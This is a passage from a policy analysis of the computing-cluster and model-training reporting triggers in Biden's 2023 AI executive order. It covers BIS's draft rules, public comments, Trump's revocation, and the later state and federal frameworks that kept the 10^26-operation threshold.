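| Multiply-accumulate | No specific rule | Counts as two operations | Settles the count |
| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

The change to "greater than" tidied up the wording. Read literally, the order covers only clusters with a capacity of exactly 10^20, which cannot be what the drafters meant. If the order is read naturally, as "at least 10^20", the new wording would have exempted only clusters with a capacity of exactly 10^20.

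Raising the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s probably would not have exempted many clusters either. NVIDIA's comparisons pair the A100 with a network that runs at 200 Gbit/s per link and the H100 with one that runs at 400 Gbit/s. The new condition could have excluded A100 clusters, but a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The higher speed may have mattered more for determining which machines counted as one cluster, because fewer ordinary datacenter networks would have been fast enough to join separate groups of machines.

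Excluding sparsity was a larger change for anyone who had used the highest figure on the datasheet. It would have raised the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold from about 25,000 to 50,000 at 8-bit precision.

BIS counted a multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, as two operations, in line with "industry conventions". The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so a literal reader could count the multiplication, the addition and the assignment of the result to D as three operations. A company that wanted a low total could have counted one, since the chip performs the whole step in a single instruction. At dense 8-bit speeds, the reporting threshold would be about 34,000 H100s if each step counts as three operations and 101,000 if it counts as one. NVIDIA's speed figures already count each step as two,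 so the BIS rule mainly prevented disputes.

BIS did not settle which number format to use when calculating a cluster's capacity, and this was the largest uncertainty. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations doubles the calculated capacity of an H100, and using 4-bit instead of 16-bit multiplies that of a Rubin chip by almost nine.

BIS's proposal clearly widened the definition in only one way, by dropping the condition that a cluster be in a single datacenter. A company with several medium-sized sites would have had to count them as one cluster if it had linked them at over 300 Gbit/s. The proposal still referred to "data center networking", which might not include long-distance cables. BIS presumably wanted to cover training runs that use several sites, but if the term did include those cables, a cloud company with fast connections between all its sites might have had to treat every AI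 chip it owned as part of one cluster, even if the chips never worked together.

BIS also proposed changing who would report. Its rule would apply to "covered U.S. persons", which the law firm Steptoe (2024) read as including American companies' foreign branches but apparently not their subsidiaries. An American company might therefore have avoided reporting a cluster abroad by having a foreign subsidiary own it.

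BIS's draft rule was also less clear than the order about existing clusters. The order applied to anyone who "possessed" one, while the binding part of the draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that kept an old cluster running could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS's introduction to the draft suggests otherwise, since it says companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information.

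### Split, scientific and shared clusters

Under the order, a company could spread one training run over several sites without owning a reportable cluster. For example, it might have three datacenters in different states, each with 40,000 H100s. For dense 8-bit operations, each datacenter would have a capacity of 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about a fifth below the reporting threshold. Together they would have 2.4 × 10^20, and at 40% utilisation they could carry out 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

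Pilz and colleagues write that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips at more than one campus. An American company would still have had to report the resulting model if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The gap was more serious for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because the interim test in section 4.2(c) covered only training on a reportable cluster. A foreign customer who split the run would have escaped the test however large the model was.

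Scientific supercomputers were not exempt. The phrase "for training AI" describes what the machines can do, so a laboratory would have had to report a large enough cluster even if it used the cluster only to simulate the weather. However, the known scientific supercomputers were too small. Scientists usually rate supercomputers by their speed in a 64-bit format. An H100 performs 67 teraFLOPS in 64-bit and about fifteen times as many in dense 16-bit. An "exascale" machine performs 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit, so one built from H100s would reach only about 15% of the reporting threshold in 16-bit.

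El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest publicly owned AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. Its 16-bit capacity was about 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the reporting threshold. If its speed doubles at 8-bit precision, as an H100's does, its capacity was still slightly below the threshold.

A cluster that only runs finished models for users also had to be reported if its chips were capable of training at 10^20 operations per second. This is sensible because an owner can switch such a cluster to training at any time. But the trigger is a poor measure of how many users a cluster can serve, which often depends more on how fast its chips read their memory than on how fast they do arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's H20, which runs some models about as well as an H100 with only a seventh of the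 computing power. It would take roughly 350,000 H20s to reach the trigger at 8-bit, compared with 50,500 H100s, so a company could have served an enormous number of users from H20s without reporting them.

A cloud company that owns the machines in a cluster clearly "possesses" it, even if thousands of customers share the machines and none could rent the whole cluster. A cloud region, the area a customer chooses to rent from, often contains several datacenters, and the owner would have had to assess each one separately. Within a datacenter, groups of chips that the company rents out separately could count as one cluster under the transitive condition if fast links connect them.

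It is less clear whether a customer that rented an entire cluster also had to report it. "Acquire" and "possess" normally suggest ownership or physical control, which a customer doesn't have. However, a company that leased a whole building and ran the machines itself could reasonably be said to possess the cluster. If both the owner and the tenant reported it, the government would have needed the location to recognise that the two reports described the same machines.

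### Clusters above the trigger from 2023 to 2026

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, probably no cluster exceeded the trigger at dense 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year from 2019 to 2025. Extrapolating back at that rate from the largest system of March 2025 gives about 5.5 × 10^19 operations per second in October 2023, roughly half the trigger. At 8-bit precision, the same estimate is slightly above the trigger. But it is probably too high, because the March 2025 system was exceptionally large, so existing clusters seem to have been below the trigger on either measure.

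In March 2025, Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the related H200. Pilz and colleagues put its 16-bit capacity at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second, twice the reporting threshold. Its 8-bit capacity was about four times the threshold. They estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion and that the site needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leading system in 2019, had less than a fiftieth of Colossus's capacity.

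It is harder to say how many other clusters were above the trigger by then. Pilz and colleagues give the combined capacity of all operational American systems in their dataset as 9.1 × 10^20 operations per second. Subtracting Colossus leaves 7.1 × 10^20, enough for at most seven other clusters above the trigger. At dense 8-bit, the limit is twelve others. The actual numbers in the dataset must be lower, since much of the capacity belongs to smaller systems.

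By the same calculation, the known Chinese systems had a combined capacity of 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second, enough for at most one cluster above the reporting threshold. All the known systems in the European Union together had a little over half the threshold.

These limits apply only to known clusters, and the dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Multiplying the counts by five or ten to correct for this would be a mistake, because companies have more reason to publicise their largest clusters than their smaller ones. But the dataset includes less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, so it could easily have missed very large Google clusters.

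In September 2024, BIS itself estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is wide for an agency that had surveyed AI developers earlier that year, but it is consistent with the public data. BIS described all of these companies as "well-resourced". At the same cost per chip as Colossus, a cluster of H100s exactly at the threshold would have cost about $3.5 billion if performance was measured at 16-bit precision, or $1.8 billion at 8-bit. The reporting duty also covered individuals and universities, but few could have owned such a cluster.

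The evidence for 2026 is less direct because Epoch AI has replaced its cluster dataset with one that tracks whole datacenter sites. If the earlier growth continued, the largest cluster would have had around 8.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision by October 2026, about 8.5 times the trigger. Pilz and colleagues projected 2 × 10^22 for June 2030, two hundred times the trigger, although they expected power supply to become the main constraint.

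New hardware makes the trigger much easier to reach. NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips has a capacity of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit and 7 × 10^20 at 8-bit. This is well above the trigger, with a third of Colossus's power supply. NVIDIA is also working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would have a capacity of 1.1 × 10^20 at 16-bit, probably more than any AI cluster in the world had in 2023.

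## Why computing capacity was reported separately from models

Biden's order required the owner of a large cluster to report it even if nobody had trained a reportable model on it. The link between the cluster trigger and the general trigger is the time a training run takes:

training time = number of operations ÷ (theoretical maximum speed × utilisation)

A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 per second at 40% utilisation. It then completes 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, compared with 12 days at full speed. The cluster trigger therefore covered owners whose machines could train a reportable general model in about a month.

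The month is a rough figure. It becomes 39 days at 30% utilisation, and 58 days if the owner calculates the cluster's maximum from 8-bit speeds but trains in a 16-bit format. The drafters may not have had a month in mind, since both thresholds are round powers of ten. Still, a developer with a cluster this fast could finish a model within weeks of deciding to train it, which is a good reason to want to know about the cluster beforehand.

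The table gives the times for smaller clusters, all at 40% utilisation.

| Theoretical maximum (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (the cluster trigger) | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^19 | 9.5 months | 7 hours |
| 10^18 | 8 years | 3 days |
| 10^17 | 79 years | 29 days |

### The case for reporting capacity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published three and a half months after the order was signed, makes the fullest argument for a duty like this. Heim and Anderljung, two of its 19 authors, also wrote leading papers on compute thresholds for models, so much of the case for both duties comes from the same circle of researchers.

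A cluster exists before any model trained on it. If a company reports that it is building a cluster capable of 5 × 10^20 operations per second, officials can calculate that the cluster will be able to perform 10^27 operations, ten times the general trigger, in about two months, even before the company has chosen a design or a dataset. Sastry and colleagues suggest using such figures to forecast which developers will matter in the coming years. The duty to report models also covered planned training, but it gave advance notice only once a company had a plan to report.

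A cluster is also hard to hide. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas a large AI supercomputer needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. Its owner has to get permits and a power supply, and construction can cost several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 datacenters had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

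Satellite photographs can show a large datacenter but not which chips it contains, and most large datacenters contain ordinary servers. An owner could also build underground, although nobody had yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer. A report from the owner provides the information about the chips, and an owner whose building is visible would find it harder to deny that it exists.

Many owners of large computing clusters train no large models themselves. Most AI developers rent their chips, and outside China a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the datacenters that can train large models. A cloud company that only rented out its machines would have had nothing to report under the duty to report models. The duty to report clusters gave the government a list of places where the owner or a customer could train a reportable model.

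Officials could also check the two kinds of report against each other. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a given model. Suppose a company reports a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 30 days on a single cluster exactly at the reporting threshold. One of the figures must be wrong, because the cluster could perform only 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time even at full speed.

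The opposite error, failing to report a model that was trained, is harder to catch, and a company would have more reason to make it. If the company reports no model, officials can tell from its cluster report that it could have trained one, but not whether it did, because it might have used the chips that month to answer users' questions. They would know which company to ask, but they would still depend on its answer.

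### Objections and replies

A slower cluster can reach 10^26 operations by running for longer. At a tenth of the reporting threshold for clusters, or 10^19 operations per second, it needs 289 days. That is a long run, but xTrimoPGLM was trained for more than five months.

Sastry and colleagues mention a less extreme case from the time, an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s. Its capacity was a fifth of the cluster threshold at 16-bit precision and two-fifths at 8-bit, so its owner would not have had to report it. At 40% utilisation, it could still have performed 10^26 operations in about five months at 16-bit precision or two and a half months at 8-bit.

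A company planning such a run still had to report the model, even though it had no cluster to report. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid slow runs. Training compute for leading models was doubling every six months, so rivals' largest models would use about three times as much compute by the end of a 289-day run as at its start.

This reply is persuasive for companies that comply, but weaker for a developer that does not report, which is the case where a separate cluster report would have been most useful. It also fails for owners that are not companies, because the duty to report models did not cover them.

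Another objection, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, is that a cluster's capacity doesn't show how it is used. They cite estimates that running finished models took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021 and made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. A list of large clusters could therefore include many that mostly run finished models for users rather than train new ones.

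One proposed remedy is for cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large jobs. The companies already record chip-hours for billing. Network traffic can also help distinguish training from serving users, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network bandwidth, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Section 4.2(a) did not require this kind of monitoring, so requiring it for American customers would have taken a further rule.

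No one independently verified what companies reported. Ansari finds that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own compute figures. This is a bigger problem for model reports than for cluster reports, because an inspector can count a cluster's chips or look at its electricity bill. An owner who reported only a tenth of a cluster's capacity would have trouble explaining the power use.

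Checking how much computation a finished training run used is much harder than checking a cluster's capacity. One proposal is to put tamper-resistant counters on the chips, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Section 4.2(a) did not provide for inspections, however, so the government could not count on capacity being easier to verify.

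The reports could have attracted spies. Cloud companies often keep the location and capacity of their large datacenters secret, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of such information would be a "uniquely attractive target" for foreign governments and commercial rivals. Employees who moved between the regulator and competing companies could also take knowledge with them.

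Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments collect only what they need, use secure channels and limit who can see the information. Cluster reports were less sensitive than model reports, because a cluster's location and total capacity reveal little about how to train a model or how a company protects its weights. But they could still disclose information that wasn't public, since the best public dataset is missing most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The risk depended on how well the Commerce Department protected the reports, and section 4.2(a) set no standard for that.

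The reporting requirement for computing clusters was unlikely to affect ordinary computer users. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for datacenters made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The threshold covered only the largest clusters of these chips.

### Why the cluster trigger does not fit biology

A cluster at the computing threshold can train a model past the biological-model threshold in about 42 minutes. A laboratory can do the same in a month with only 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the reportable capacity, or about 100 H100s in a 16-bit format.

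The largest known biological models could also be trained on clusters far too small to require reporting. The 768 A100s that trained xTrimoPGLM had a combined maximum of 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second in a 16-bit format, or 0.24% of the reporting threshold. The 2,048 H100s that trained Evo 2 could reach about 2% of the threshold in 16-bit and 4% in 8-bit.

Cluster reports would not have helped officials find an unreported biological model trained on a large cluster either. A 42-minute run is about a thousandth of a month's work for a cluster at the reporting threshold, so it would not stand out among the other jobs.

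A cluster threshold matching the biological-model threshold would have been about 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s. At Colossus's cost per chip, these would cost about $3.5 million, which many universities and companies can afford. Most of those universities and companies would have had no connection to biology, and a report of 100 chips wouldn't show whether the owner planned to train on biological data.

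Sastry and colleagues accept this limit. They think compute-based rules work best when the risk comes from a few very large general models, and that such rules cannot reliably cover the hardware needed to train or run small specialised ones. Running a model takes even less computing power than training it. They see the order's lower threshold for biological models as a recognition of the problem, and that threshold did extend the duty to report models to smaller ones. But a company that trained a biological model above 10^23 operations without reporting it would probably have had no reportable cluster to draw attention to the model.

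### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c), which covers foreign customers, combined two tests that section 4.2(b) kept separate. Under its interim criteria, a foreign customer's model counted only if its training exceeded the general computing threshold and took place on a cluster that met the reporting threshold.

| | Sections 4.2(a) and (b) | Section 4.2(c) |
|---|---|---|
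| Who reports | Model developers and cluster owners | American cloud companies, about foreign customers |
| General models | More than 10^26 operations on any cluster | More than 10^26 operations on a qualifying cluster |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Clusters | Reportable by themselves | Only part of the test for a model |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

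Requiring both conditions made the test much narrower. A foreign customer could have trained a model for 289 days on a cluster capable of 10^19 operations per second and used more than 10^26 operations without triggering a report, whereas an American company that did the same would have had to report its model.

The drafters may have wanted to make compliance easier. A cloud company can readily identify the customers who use its largest clusters, while adding up smaller jobs over many months takes more work. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million from a cloud company, so only large companies would buy that much. (Their assumptions of $5.60 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation actually give about $520 million.)

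Section 4.2(c) has no biological threshold, probably because it concerned models that could help with cyberattacks, and a protein model is of little use for breaking into a computer. Biden based the section on a national emergency over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities". Sastry and colleagues add that others had already proposed such customer checks to close a loophole in American export controls, which stopped Chinese organisations from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them.

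On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that combined the reports on AI training with an older plan for identity checks. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), Trump had ordered rules on identity checks for foreign cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, and Biden added the reports on AI.

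AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text of the proposed rule under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

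BIS did not include a number in its definition of a "large AI model". It planned to publish the technical conditions later and, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, to update them as technology advanced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. The definition would still have left out most biological models, because a model also had to be capable of aiding malicious cyber activity.

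In April 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at CSET, supported the identity checks but urged BIS to delay the reports on AI training. They thought BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor training when criminals could use a model someone else had already published. They also found the definition too broad, since most recent language models can write code and might therefore count. They recommended a compute threshold, which they thought was imperfect but probably the best option.

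Feldgoise and Dohmen were mainly concerned that customers could switch to cloud companies outside the proposed rule. BIS had no power over foreign cloud companies, and the rule also did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. A developer might also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them exceeded the threshold. For example, if four companies each performed 5 × 10^25 operations, the total would be twice the general trigger, but no single company would have a run to report. Feldgoise and Dohmen therefore wanted BIS to persuade allied governments to adopt similar rules first.

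The rule was still a proposal when AGORA collected its copy in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but it did not by itself end the plan for identity checks, which came from an order Trump issued in 2021.

Ansari cites Biden's order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is feasible in practice. This overstates the evidence, because the order only told BIS to propose a reporting rule, and cloud companies never had to follow one.

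In May 2025, BIS announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls from the end of Biden's term. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, in the National Law Review, concluded that no American export control would then restrict the sale of cloud computing. BIS also issued a policy statement on activities involving AI training chips that may need export authorisation, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But requiring permission for certain transactions would not give officials the regular record of foreign training runs that section 4.2(c) was meant to create.

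## How the triggers were applied, revised and revoked, and what later rules kept

The reporting duty for American developers and cluster owners got further than the rule for cloud companies. BIS collected information under it once, in early 2024. It then drafted a rule for regular reports but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

### The survey of January 2024

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. Two days before the deadline, on 26 January 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. When BIS described the survey in the Federal Register that September, it mentioned companies that had "completed the survey", so at least some answered. It did not say how many companies received it or what they reported.

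BIS's choice of recipients suited the general trigger better than the biological and cluster triggers. A cloud company that owned a reportable cluster but trained no large models did not fit BIS's description of recipients, although section 4.2(a) required it to report. A biology company fit the description only if BIS regarded protein or DNA models as potential dual-use foundation models, and the order did not make clear whether they were.

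A single survey also covers only the plans that companies have at the time. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 five months after the survey, and a company that began planning a similar model in February 2024 would not have been surveyed about it.

### Quarterly reports

In the draft rule of 11 September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports. Americans and American organisations would have had to tell BIS about training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and clusters above 10^20 operations per second, that they were working on or planned for the next six months. The draft set these deadlines:

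| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned training runs and clusters | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions about them | 30 days |
| Corrections to an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days |
| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 days |
| Confirmation that there is nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

A company would have sent BIS a short email notice, then answered questions from BIS that had to cover training plans, security, the ownership of model weights and red-teaming results. After reporting even one training run, it would have had to confirm seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report before it could stop filing, which would have taken almost two years.

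Each notice looked six months ahead, so BIS would usually have learned of a large run before it started. But a fast developer could still have finished one between two notices. If a company had decided on 16 April to train a model on a cluster exactly at the cluster trigger, it could have reached 10^26 operations by mid-May at 40% utilisation, two months before its next notice was due.

The order had left open whether universities had to report their models. BIS's draft included them by defining a company as any organised group of persons, with academic institutions and research centres as examples. The definition would have mattered most in biology, where universities produce most of the models, but BIS left biological models out of the draft.

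BIS wrote only that models above the biological trigger would "be addressed in a separate survey". It did not explain why it was separating them, when it would issue the survey or what questions the survey would include. Trump revoked the order a little over four months later. Unless BIS issued the survey in those months, companies never received a form written for the biological trigger.

BIS seems to have considered only the general trigger when it estimated how many companies the rule would affect. It wrote that the order's minimum threshold "exceeds all or virtually all models in use". This was a fair description of the general trigger of 10^26 operations, but the order's minimum was 10^23, which at least two biological models had already passed.

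BIS estimated that its draft rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year in total from the companies that would newly have to report. With 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, that is about 333 hours each, or $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is very little for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

### Why BIS called the reports a defence matter

Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, had called using the Defense Production Act to compel disclosure "very aggressive". The Act lets the president demand information from anyone to study whether American industry can supply the country's defence. In its draft rule, BIS justified using the Act by arguing that AI models were becoming part of that supply.

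Its argument was roughly that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and satellites, and that more capable models could improve such equipment further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build these models, and whether to encourage more of them. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and hard enough to sabotage, and it had to prepare for enemies who use AI to develop weapons.

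The argument fits large clusters well, because a count of the companies able to build advanced models has to include those with the necessary hardware. It fits biological models less well, because protein models don't guide missiles and only its last step, about enemies developing weapons, clearly applies to them. That would have been a sensible reason to deal with biology separately, but BIS did not give it.

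### What commenters wanted changed

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked specifically about the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the storage of the reports.

The most concrete suggestion about a threshold is in a footnote to the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, thought 10^19 operations per second might suit clusters better than 10^20. It pointed out that a cluster running at 10^20 could train a 10^26-operation model in 11 days and a reportable biological model in 1,000 seconds. It estimated that training a 10^26-operation model in one quarter would require 10^19 operations per second, to the nearest power of ten.

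These figures assume that a cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at 10^19 would need nine and a half months, and a cluster would need to be at about 3 × 10^19 to finish within a quarter. The institute's standard therefore supports a lower cluster trigger, but not clearly one as low as 10^19. That figure corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at dense 16-bit speeds, and Jeff Alstott of RAND had wanted owners of that many advanced chips to report.

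The Future of Life Institute kept the order's 10^20 threshold for its main proposal, a national registry of large groups of AI chips. Owners would register individual chips, manufacturers would report large sales, and cloud companies would check the identity of large American customers as well as foreign ones. Mechanisms built into the chips would eventually confirm their location. Counting chips avoids disputes about number formats, because the count is the same whether a chip calculates in 8 bits or 16. The format would still matter, however, to an owner unsure whether its cluster was large enough to register.

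The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepted compute thresholds but wanted BIS to revise them regularly. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) argues that better algorithms, fine-tuning and other improvements made after training let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models.

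BIS also expected to revise the thresholds, but apparently upward. It wrote that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", which suggests raising the thresholds as more companies reached them. A threshold meant to keep covering the same few leading companies has to rise with their spending, but one meant to track a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. The order does not specify which aim the Secretary of Commerce should follow.

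Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to compute thresholds altogether in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. She argued that they could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first objection is consistent with MIRI's concern and with the evidence from biology. The second is weak against the rule BIS proposed, because few open-source projects can pay for 10^26 operations. It would have been stronger against a rule that included the biological trigger, since small academic groups publish many of the models in biology.

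The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, did not object to the thresholds. It wanted annual instead of quarterly reports because its members believed that BIS had underestimated the work. Each report would need input from the teams that run the computers, train and test the models, forecast customer demand and handle legal questions. The Chamber took BIS's estimate to mean at most 333 hours per company, but 333 is the minimum, because BIS estimated 5,000 hours for all companies combined. If only five companies had to report, that would be 1,000 hours each.

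Annual reports would also have weakened the rule considerably. A cluster just large enough to meet the reporting threshold can complete a reportable run in about a month, so officials could have learned of a model most of a year after its developer finished it. MIRI suggested matching the reporting schedule to the usual length of large training runs, with extra reports on important surprises. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unforeseen abilities within a week of finding them. Either proposal would have covered the time between quarterly notices without making every company report more often.

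METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supports the proposal and does not request changes to the thresholds. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was more concerned with what companies would report. The order named four subjects for red-teaming, including biological weapons. BIS listed them in the proposed rule's introduction but not in its binding text, and METR asked BIS to add them there.

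METR also noticed the awkward wording of BIS's request that companies describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a higher score means a more dangerous model, so a company that took the wording literally would have reported what it had done to make its model more dangerous, not safer.

For biology, METR recommended multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, a benchmark of research skills and experiments that compare people working with and without a chatbot. All of these test language models. A protein model cannot answer a multiple-choice question, so a company with such a model would have had to find other tests or report that it had none.

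Under the draft, companies would send their notices by email, and commenters of all kinds worried about leaks. METR asked for end-to-end encryption and strict limits on access, MIRI for several levels of confidentiality, and the Chamber for an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars their release unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This promise met most of the Chamber's concern, but it did not prevent spies from reading unencrypted emails.

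### The order that ended the duty

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump gave no reason specific to AI in that order.

Many accounts instead name Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. The OECD (2026) does so in its database of AI policies, and gives that order the date of the earlier one. The mistake is easy to make because Trump wrote in the first section of the later order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Further down, however, he referred to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which had evidently been cancelled already.

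In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which accompanies the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order. He added that the national emergency over malicious cyber activities, on which Biden had based the planned reports on foreign cloud customers, remained in effect.

In the second order, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's instructions, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Until those changes were made, agencies had to grant every available exemption. There was little to undo for the reporting duty, because companies had already answered the survey and BIS's draft rule had never taken effect.

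The Secretary of Commerce never replaced the provisional numbers in section 4.2(b), so they applied for as long as the order was in force, just under 15 months.

### What became of the draft rule

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when the AI policy database AGORA collected the copy summarised in its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS listed it at the "Final Rule Stage" in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, months after the order was revoked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). BIS appears to have issued neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal since.

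The listing was probably a leftover, since Trump had told agencies to remove such requirements. But BIS could legally have continued with the rule if the administration had wanted the reports. It had cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to the Commerce Department, and both remained in force after Biden's order was revoked. In the same agenda, BIS marked another Biden-era rule, on AI exports, as being rescinded, but it did not mark the reporting rule that way.

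### The cluster trigger in a vetoed California bill

The closest copy of the cluster trigger is in SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with three of the order's features: transitive connections of over 100 Gbit/s, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and the ability to train AI.

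The California bill fixed two problems in the executive order's definition of a computing cluster. It changed "of" 10^20 operations per second to "at least" 10^20, and it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. BIS dropped the same requirement in its own draft a few weeks later. But the bill's definition did not specify a number format either, so an owner of 60,000 H100s would have been as unsure under the bill as under the order whether the cluster met the threshold.

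The California bill would have required owners of clusters that met the definition to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A model was covered if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Owners would not have had to report the clusters themselves to the government. Biden's plan for cloud companies applied only to foreign customers, but the bill would also have covered American ones.

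The federal duty did not require cluster reports to name the customers renting the machines, though the cloud company usually knows who they are. SB 1047 would have helped with this weakness by requiring the company to identify customers before selling them computing time. The bill had no lower threshold for biological models, so a customer training a protein model with 10^24 operations would not have triggered the check.

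### State laws that kept 10^26

Later rules kept more of the general trigger. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes three state measures that use it: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had just passed when the firm wrote in June 2026. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also comes from Biden's order.

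No known biological model comes close to meeting this definition. A developer might also argue that its biological model is not a foundation model, much as it could have disputed whether the model's data was "broad" under Biden's order.

The definition also depends only on how a model was trained, so owning a large cluster does not make a company a frontier model developer. Latham & Watkins mention no separate threshold for clusters or biological models in any of the three measures, but their summary is brief and concerns the definition of a frontier model.

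The states had reason to copy 10^26 because companies already knew the number and a developer working in several states could use one calculation for all of them.

### The federal test of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show their most capable models to the government before release. The order calls these "covered frontier models" but does not define them by training compute or in any other way.

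Instead, according to Latham & Watkins, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well models carry out cyber operations. They also had to decide what result makes a model a covered one. A participating developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to selected "trusted partners".

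| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
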